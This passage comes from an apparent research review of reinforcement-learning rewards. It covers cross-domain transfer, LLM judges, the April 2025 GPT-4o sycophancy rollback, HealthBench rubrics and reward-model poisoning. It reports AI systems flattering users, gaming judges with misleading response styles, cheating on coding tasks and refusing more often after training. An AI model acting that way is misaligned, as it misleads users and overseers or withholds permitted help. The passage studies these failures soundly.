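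Most first-stage gains survived, which is consistent with results from a larger project. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained on one domain after another, and reports that later stages rarely damaged performance in earlier domains and sometimes improved it.

### Length, style and the judges' taste

Language models judged both conversation benchmarks, so a policy could win by writing what such judges like, which may include longer answers. The median AlpacaEval answer had 729 tokens after chat training and about 440 after training with a verifier. But the AlpacaEval score already corrects for length, and discounting both length and formatting on Arena-Hard narrowed the gap between these runs only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

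Changing the judge made more difference. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the chat run's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and its lead over the maths verifier run fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. On Arena-Hard, the lead fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. The chat run still won clearly on both benchmarks, so the direction of the result is secure, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the judge.

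The final AlpacaEval 2 score is also less certain than it looks. The chat run scored 45.1 after ten passes through the data and 61.2 after fifteen, while two runs with smaller reward models finished at about 54. Arena-Hard scores varied much less, with 79.4 for the chat run and 80.3 and 81.3 for the other two.

Judging answers with a second language model can't rule out a preference that it shares with the reward model. Automatic judges rated Bhaskar and colleagues' chat-trained 8-billion-parameter model, in the version without written reasoning, above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on both AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. But when people blindly ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts, they ranked the larger model's answer higher 60 percent of the time. With 50 prompts this could be chance, but it is a reason to distrust large gains that only a model has judged.

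They also counted habits that people associate with reward hacking. In the same version of the model, reinforcement learning made the average answer 166 words longer and added nearly seven bullet points. The share of answers containing self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 11 percentage points, and the share that ended by offering more help to keep the user engaged rose by 18. None of these changes makes an answer more correct, though some users may like them.

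### Does a weak reward starve its domain?

In the Riverside experiment, chat training improved maths, which counts against the idea that a domain can improve only through a good reward of its own. The results are much more consistent with the weaker claim that conversation lags when models are trained with verifiers alone, because verifiers don't reward most of what makes a conversational answer good.

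The results are less informative about what a truly bad reward would do. All three reward models in the Riverside runs came from the Skywork-V2 family and learned from the same preference data. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself recognise some correct reasoning. If so, their maths runs show that a developer can do without a verifier for a while, but they don't show that the reward model's accuracy is unimportant. A direct test would use a reward model known to be poor at maths.

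The Princeton study did try a weaker reward model, ArmoRM. Without written reasoning, the policy scored −10.2 on WildBench after training with ArmoRM, about the same as before training, and 32.6 after training with a Skywork-V2 model. So the Riverside finding that a smaller reward model works nearly as well probably doesn't extend to a worse one.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found that chat training lowered the same Llama model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 50.5 to 36.8. They attribute the drop to the reward model's difficulty detecting whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding commas. The RewardBench 2 results show the same weakness. The Riverside benchmarks don't test how well a model follows such instructions.

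Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same kind of loss can follow training with an accurate reward. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on maths with a verifier, its IFEval score fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and its accuracy at refusing harmful requests fell from 74.0 to 66.3 on one test. Some of these losses may come simply from training on a different task.

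The experiment's small scale also limits what it can show. The best single-stage run on the 4-billion-parameter model raised AIME accuracy to 14.3 percent, about where DeepSeek's R1-Zero started its far longer training. An exact reward may matter little while training is bringing out abilities the model already has, but much more later, once the policy has trained long enough to have learned to exploit errors in the reward model, as DeepSeek feared.

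The Riverside team also did not test the quality of the policies' advice. A policy could improve on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and still tell the patient with the changing mole to wait until after the summer to have it checked.

### Maths training that lowers coding scores

A study from Shanghai seems to contradict the Riverside results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on maths, code and logic puzzles, separately and together. They conclude that maths training helps with puzzles but often hurts coding. Their maths data came from DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, and CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. All scores are percentages, and the last column averages two puzzle tests.

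| Training data | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 24.1 |
| CountDown | 67.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| DeepScaleR and CountDown | 72.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 22.4 |
| Code | 50.8 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 22.6 |
| Maths, code and puzzles | 73.6 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 49.7 |

Li and colleagues' results fit a difference in prompt format better than their suggestion that maths and code call for different kinds of reasoning. With DeepScaleR, the HumanEval score rose by 12 points and the MBPP score fell by 26, although both tests consist of short Python problems. A real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. The researchers gave three worked examples with each MBPP problem and none with HumanEval, so the trained model may have handled the MBPP format badly and the HumanEval format well.

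Their test of prompt templates, the fixed text placed around a question, supports this. They trained a base model only on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then measured its MBPP score with three templates, keeping the weights the same. The model scored 3.0 percent with a plain template, 51.8 percent with the template from training, and 64.4 percent with Qwen's usual template. The last score is almost exactly the untrained model's.

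Format probably inflates the transfer to puzzles as well. On one of the two puzzle tests, the untrained model scored 0.3 percent. Training on code alone raised that to 31.2 percent, about what the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores with no further training. But some of the transfer from maths is real, since the instruction-tuned version's score on knights-and-knaves puzzles rose from 10.1 to 25.0 percent after DeepScaleR training.

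The measurements in both studies can therefore be correct. The Riverside team presented each coding problem as a user's instruction, fixed incorrect line breaks in some responses, and trained on varied competition problems. CountDown, which did the most damage in the Shanghai study, always requires a short equation. Adding DeepScaleR to it undid most of the harm. The starting model matters too, since CountDown training cut the base model's HumanEval score by 46 points but the instruction-tuned model's by only 3.

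All the Shanghai runs used rule-based rewards for correct answers, so errors in a learned reward model didn't cause their lopsided results, and better reward models would not have prevented them. Broader training data did prevent them, as the run on all three domains had the highest overall average and kept both coding scores above the untrained model's.

The direction of transfer between maths and code may reverse depending on the task. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to choose the best of several candidate answers. Training on maths improved their choices in code, but training on code did little for their choices in maths. The paper attributes the smaller gains from code training partly to incomplete unit tests.

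### Predicting which skills transfer

The small-update formula can't predict transfer between domains. Cheng and colleagues offer a simplified theory that can, at least in principle. A policy first picks a strategy, such as deriving a formula or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Training on one prompt changes how often the policy picks each strategy there, and part of the change carries over to similar prompts. For a strategy's share of the responses to a new prompt,

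new share ∝ old share × (share on the training prompt after training / share before)^c

The symbol ∝ means that the shares must then be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent c measures how much the two prompts overlap in the model's internal representation. With many training prompts, each contributes one such factor.

Suppose that maths training raises derivation from 50 to 80 percent of attempts and cuts search from 50 to 20 percent. On a programming task with an overlap of 0.5, the policy used to search 60 percent of the time and derive 40 percent of the time. The formula gives 0.60 × √0.4 = 0.38 for search and 0.40 × √1.6 = 0.51 for derivation. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, search has dropped to 43 percent. The same training and reward have made the policy worse at the task if it needs search, and better if derivation works.

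According to the theory, the starting model also matters because the old shares differ between models. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. On a tool-use test, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6. On a planning test, Qwen's score rose from 54.3 to 66.1, while Gemma's fell from 69.3 to 65.0.

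To look for shifts in strategy, the researchers had a language model classify Qwen's responses to 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier ones, though such a strategy may only have been rare before training, since 16 samples can miss it. The theory is still hard to use for forecasts because it treats the model's internal representation as fixed and requires a developer to know the overlaps and which strategies each task needs.

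Some strategies are useful almost everywhere, so training on them should transfer widely. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 multi-step programming tasks. The reward was the share of checks passed, or zero if the model broke something that had worked before. Scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six test benchmarks, including four that came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. The paper concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that it carried over a way of finishing work from the training tasks.

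## Health and personal advice: a failed update and a targeted reward

By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health, according to a figure in Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It had added a reward based on their approval when training the update. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that a reward for good judgement had improved health advice and much else.

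### Why approval is a poor guide to good advice

People who ask for advice often can't tell whether the answer is good. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not distinguish doctors' answers to medical questions from AI-generated ones. They rated the AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', even when those answers had low accuracy. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would have rewarded the inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors'.

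Users also rate answers too early to catch many mistakes. A patient who hears that a changing mole can wait may feel relieved, rate the answer highly, and discover the mistake a year later.

People also like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version affirmed what the person had done and the other did not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another experiment, which gave 804 people written scenarios, found the same preference and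 larger effects on judgement. Cheng and colleagues later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. They measured intentions rather than later behaviour, so the results don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

Reward models can learn this preference for agreement from the people whose choices train them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, in forms such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

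The effect of such a gap on a policy follows from the training objective. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, it multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Suppose the starting policy endorses a false belief with probability p, and every endorsing answer scores g points more than every correction. After training, the probability of endorsing it is

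p × exp(g/β) / (p × exp(g/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3, g = 1 and β = 1, endorsement rises from 30 to 54 percent. Halving β, the penalty on drift, raises it to 76 percent. If β stays at 1 and the reward model favours corrections by the same amount, endorsement falls to 14 percent. A policy that starts at 2 percent reaches only 5 percent, so a reward that favours endorsement does less damage to a model that already gets the facts right almost every time.

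Shapira and colleagues checked the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less so where it favoured correction. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would keep endorsement at 30 percent. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy could exploit the detector's errors. They did not train a policy with this penalty.

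They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT collects ratings this way through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from users' conversations and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

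OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

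A modest change in the weights of reward signals can reverse which reply scores higher. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the approval signal scores the flattering reply 1.0 point higher. With weights of 80 percent for the primary signal and 20 percent for approval, the honest reply leads by 0.28 points. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. Training repeats the comparison over many updates, so even a small lead can change a model's behaviour considerably.

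It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, attributes the problem to several changes and calls this an early assessment. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither includes measurements, such as the result of the same training without the new reward.

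OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. In offline tests, it ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

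The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. These users seemed to like the new version. But the test relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, including thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was badly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval without giving better advice.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

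Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. Most of these measures would help OpenAI notice a bad update rather than train a better model. In training, OpenAI said it would steer models away from sycophancy and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should reveal some mistakes that a quick rating misses, but it still measures users' approval.

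### HealthBench: asking physicians in advance

A developer can ask experts beforehand what a good answer should contain, instead of asking users whether they liked it. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a benchmark it released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Each conversation has its own rubric, which an LLM judge applies.

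Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give the scoring rule for HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 tasks for clinicians. Useful content earns points and errors lose them:

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

An invented rubric for the patient with the changing mole could give 8 points for advising a prompt examination, 4 for asking about bleeding or growth, and 3 for explaining plainly why changes matter. It could subtract 9 for saying that waiting is safe. A reply that advises a prompt examination and explains why changes matter scores 11/15, or 73 percent. A friendly reply that gives the same explanation but says it is safe to wait until after the summer scores −6/15, or −40 percent, although the patient might prefer it. HealthBench Professional also subtracts about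 1.5 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

The same kind of grader can supply a reward during training, but that reward depends on physicians agreeing about what counts as meeting a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, in which 186 physicians marked responses against 34 widely used criteria. When two or more physicians marked the same response against the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 35 percent of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. GPT-4.1, as the grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

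Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in their marks. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and the remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that better-written scenarios would reduce disagreement. But missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it is unexplained.

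Physicians agreed most on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows arithmetically from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a response's quality from the same physicians' marks, but a weaker pattern remained after they corrected for this. If the pattern holds in training, a physician-written rubric should work well for removing dangerous advice but become less useful as the policy improves and more of its responses are borderline.

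### A reward for good judgement

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used written criteria to reward 15 traits they wanted a model to show in every domain. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and planning for what could go wrong.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law, education or engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues steered the model towards difficult cases with competing interests, pressure from the user or uncertain facts, where neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The reply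 has to retract the claim clearly, invent no new citations, and distinguish the evidence on Crohn's disease from the stronger evidence on ulcerative colitis.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5 percent of those data with the trait conversations. They then varied the domains and the reward in further runs, always replacing 5 percent of the data:

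| Domains of the new conversations | Reward on them | Tested on | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | Trait criteria | 53 varied evaluations | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| Health only | Trait criteria | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| All except health and science | Trait criteria | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from all 12 domains |
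| All 12 | General helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

Of the main model's 53 results, 30 were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines. The model did better than the baseline on nine of ten health and mental health evaluations. On two tests of mental health support, for example, it scored 0.479 and 0.519, compared with the baseline's 0.385 and 0.463.

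The model trained in good judgement using only health conversations also cheated less in programming. On coding tasks that had no honest solution, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this kind of transfer initially surprised them and partly inspired the project. A good reward in an open-ended domain can therefore improve behaviour in a domain where verifiers usually supply the reward.

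The helpfulness run used the same conversations as the main run but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the trait criteria. It produced no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations, while the trait criteria significantly improved seven, which suggests that the gains depended on the criteria and not on the conversations alone. In the Riverside experiment, most of the gain in conversation came from changing the prompts. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. An ordinary reward model already gives high scores to fluent, thorough replies, which help on AlpacaEval, but retracting a claim or admitting uncertainty may add little to a reply's score.

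Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Across the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests and the baseline 13.2 percent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, where the trained model had a perfect score, refusals rose from 7 to 40 percent.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measure traits that the model had trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.061, and on OpenAI's internal version of HealthBench it was only 0.018. The gain on medical questions was larger, at 0.078. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, with refusals included, the average improvement was 3.6 points, compared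 with 9.1 for the whole set.

The training did not reduce other abilities. The model scored 76.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, compared with 71.5 for the baseline. It scored 30.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with 23.4. Scores in competition mathematics and instruction following also rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance. The seven-point gain in software engineering is odd, because the training replaced a twentieth of the usual data with conversations about judgement. Careful habits may have carried over, or the baseline may have had an unlucky run. The significance tests, including those for the alignment results, account for variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs.

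The improved advice was also harder to undo with a prompt. When an instruction at the start of the conversation pushed the models towards bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336.

### Bad labels in one domain spread to others

If good criteria in one domain can improve behaviour elsewhere, bad preference data may worsen it. *Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations. Researchers first found it in language models trained on insecure code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) looked for it in reward models.

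Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two leading reward models, the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. Each pair had a sound answer and a harmful but plausible one, and the labels marked the harmful one as preferred. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer says a medical professional must see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. They kept the users' own beliefs and plans out of the questions so that the reward models could not simply learn to favour agreement with the user. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

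They tested the results on 799 new pairs, which a different language model had written. The table shows how often the Llama version scored the harmful answer higher, in percent:

| Domain | Before fine-tuning | Politeness | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Financial | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
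| Career | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Sports | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Technology and security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| All pairs | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

A developer who relied on RewardBench 2 could easily miss this. The overall score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical fine-tuning and to 79.0 after the financial fine-tuning, both still above the unmodified Qwen version's 77.9. The safety score, which mainly measures whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests, fell from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively.

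Puri and Prakash traced the reversal to the last step of the calculation, where the reward model turns the whole conversation into a vector and multiplies it by a fixed second vector to get the score. Before fine-tuning, the vectors for the sound and harmful answers to a question were about 28 degrees apart, and the sound answer scored 37 points higher on average. Any narrow fine-tuning, including the harmless kind, brought the vectors to within about 4 degrees of each other. After politeness training, the sound answer scored only 3 points higher. Training on the harmful labels therefore only had to turn the vectors a few degrees for the harmful answers to score higher.

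The politeness result may matter more in practice, since developers are much more likely to train for politeness than for harm. After being trained for politeness, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 22 percent of the medical pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest this happened because the politer answers in their training data were also less specific, and because harmful answers tend to be more reassuring. A reward for warmth could therefore make medical advice worse even if every training example is medically sound.

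The experiment was also extreme in that every label in the harmful sets was wrong, whereas only a minority are wrong in real preference data. Both reward models came from the same developer, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with the altered versions. The damage was also smaller outside practical advice. On eight broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer in 17 percent of pairs after the medical training and 37 percent after the financial training.

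### Can developers reward advice well?

Models may be worse at giving advice than at writing code because few developers have tried to build a good reward for advice, rather than because no good reward is possible. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports this explanation. The company says that personal advice had not been a primary focus, and its release process had no sycophancy test. A year later, its researchers improved health advice by changing the reward on 5 percent of the training data.

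Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then added relationship guidance to the training data for the newer Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship conversations was half that of Opus 4.6, and other domains improved too. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

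Reward models also seem better at telling good advice from bad than their reputation suggests. Before Puri and Prakash altered it, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred the sound answer in all 799 pairs. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often failed when a user had stated a wrong belief. The two studies used different questions, but a loose comparison suggests that reward models err more from favoring what the user wants to hear than from lacking medical or financial knowledge. Developers can correct this bias with better labels or an explicit criterion. The 799 pairs were probably easier to judge than a policy's own mistakes, though, because a language model had written the bad answers specifically to be harmful.

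Dai and colleagues' work supports both explanations. In their method, language models write clinical tasks and rubrics, and another model trains on them. They first tested each rubric by having a model write a useless answer that met as many criteria as possible. In nearly 99 percent of cases, this answer scored higher than an honest one or came within 20 points of it. Many criteria, for instance, required only that an answer mention a topic. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on unrepaired rubrics raised its HealthBench Professional score only from 37.4 to 39.2. With the full method, which repairs the rubrics and also keeps improving the tasks, the score reached 51.6.

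Reward quality explains only part of the 12.4-point difference. When Dai and colleagues added the adversarial tests and repairs to a version of the method that already improved its tasks and rubrics, a smaller model gained 2.7 points. The full method used no human labels, so the cost of expert time does not rule out a useful reward for health advice, though the 99 percent figure shows that a developer could easily build a bad one.

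Health advice may no longer lag as much as the argument assumes. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0 percent on HealthBench and o3, a later reasoning model, scored 59.8 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional and physicians' written answers scored 43.7. OpenAI designed both benchmarks, and a model can learn to include the points that rubrics tend to list. A physician writing for a colleague may leave some out without giving worse advice.

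In health, then, the gap comes more from the lack of a well-built reward than from any basic impossibility of building one. Physicians agree enough about what makes an answer dangerous that a rubric can train models to avoid such answers. The case is weaker for relationships, grief or faith, where people disagree about what good advice would achieve. Anthropic says that what good guidance means and how to measure it are open questions. A reward that penalizes flattery removes one fault, but it doesn't show a model whether someone should forgive a sibling or leave a job.

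None of the rewards in these studies uses what later happened to the person who asked. A rubric can reward a model for telling a patient with a changing mole to see a doctor this week, but a developer would need follow-up data to learn which wording persuades patients to go.

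## Tasks without an answer key: training on judges and rubrics

Physicians can write a rubric for health advice, but a language model usually has to apply it during training. *DeepSeek-R1* used judges sparingly, and newer models rely on them much more. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 replaces the usual reward model with a rubric-guided judge, and the policy itself serves as that judge. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks the responses in a tournament. Training this heavily against a judge gives the policy many chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

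### Small judges under a gold-standard judge

Nobody can afford to have people grade every response in a long training run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, therefore used the same substitution as Gao and colleagues and let a strong model stand in for people. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave each response a score from 0 to 9. The experiment had four steps:

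1. The gold-standard judge scored responses to prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data, which yielded about 164,000 examples.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Non-reasoning judges gave a score at once. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. They learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − error²/81, so that a score three points off earned 0.89.
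3. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO, on 117,000 other prompts and for up to 1,200 steps.
4. During training, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The table shows how well some of the small judges agreed with the gold standard before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies.

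| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

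The policies soon exploited the non-reasoning judges they were trained on. Most reached the judge's maximum reward of 9 while their gold-standard scores dropped. A larger judge only delayed the drop and raised the peak score before it. None of the four KL penalty strengths that Liu and colleagues tried prevented the drop.

With the reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's responses from a run with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned a consistent way of writing responses that misled the judge into scoring them highly, rather than learning to answer better. The gold-standard judge's instructions already warned about responses crafted to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions several times did not help it detect these responses.

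Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses therefore predicted the outcome poorly. The 14B judge with rubrics had slightly higher agreement than either of the successful reasoning judges, but policies still exploited it. Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning mattered more. Imitation may pass on the larger judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge can also exploit the large one. The experiment did not test this directly, but it would explain why the 8B judge that learned to reason without imitation produced no such gains.

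### When the benchmark shares the grader's weaknesses

The misleading responses also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy using a small reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The scores below are style-adjusted win rates, in percent.

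| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained on the comparing judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained on the scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

The hard prompts include open-ended software problems and mathematics. Both Llama policies got their scores by misleading the judge. The scores alone would suggest that the second policy excelled at writing and the first was nearly as good as o3 at everything.

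If a benchmark's judge has the same weaknesses as the training judge, a domain with an exploitable reward can appear to improve the most, even though one would expect it to lag behind. This is a serious problem for anyone reading a capability profile. A gain on competition mathematics is much harder to fake in this way because answers are checked against a key. A ten-point gain in writing is therefore weaker evidence of new skill than a ten-point gain in mathematics, and a profile that lists them side by side does not show this difference.

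The usual check for reward hacking, comparing the training reward with a stronger grader's scores, would not have detected a problem here because both were high. A judge from another developer might have done better, because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share more weaknesses than unrelated models do. The result is also an extreme case, since the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on the benchmark.

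Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong about what people prefer, even when no policy has trained against them. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a group of judges that had matched human ratings of older short stories fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65. On 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training, the judges' combined scores favoured the reasoning model 59 times. Seven human readers gave the reasoning model's stories only 55 percent of their votes. All five judge configurations favoured the reasoning model, so comparing them did not reveal the gap between their scores and the human votes. The judges tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences.

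### How separate criteria become one reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the company Scale AI, combines a judge's marks on the separate criteria with this formula:

(points for desirable criteria met + points for undesirable ones avoided) / all points

The invented rubric for the patient with the changing mole has three desirable criteria, worth 8, 4 and 3 points, and a 9-point penalty for saying that waiting is safe. Counting the penalty, the points total 24.

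- Reply A advises an examination this week (8 points), explains why changes matter (3) and avoids the penalty (9). It earns 20 points, or 83 percent.
- Reply B gives the same explanation but says the patient can wait until after the summer. It earns 3 points, or 13 percent.
- Reply C gives the explanation and mentions that doctors can examine moles, without telling the patient to see one. It earns 3 + 9 = 12 points, or 50 percent.

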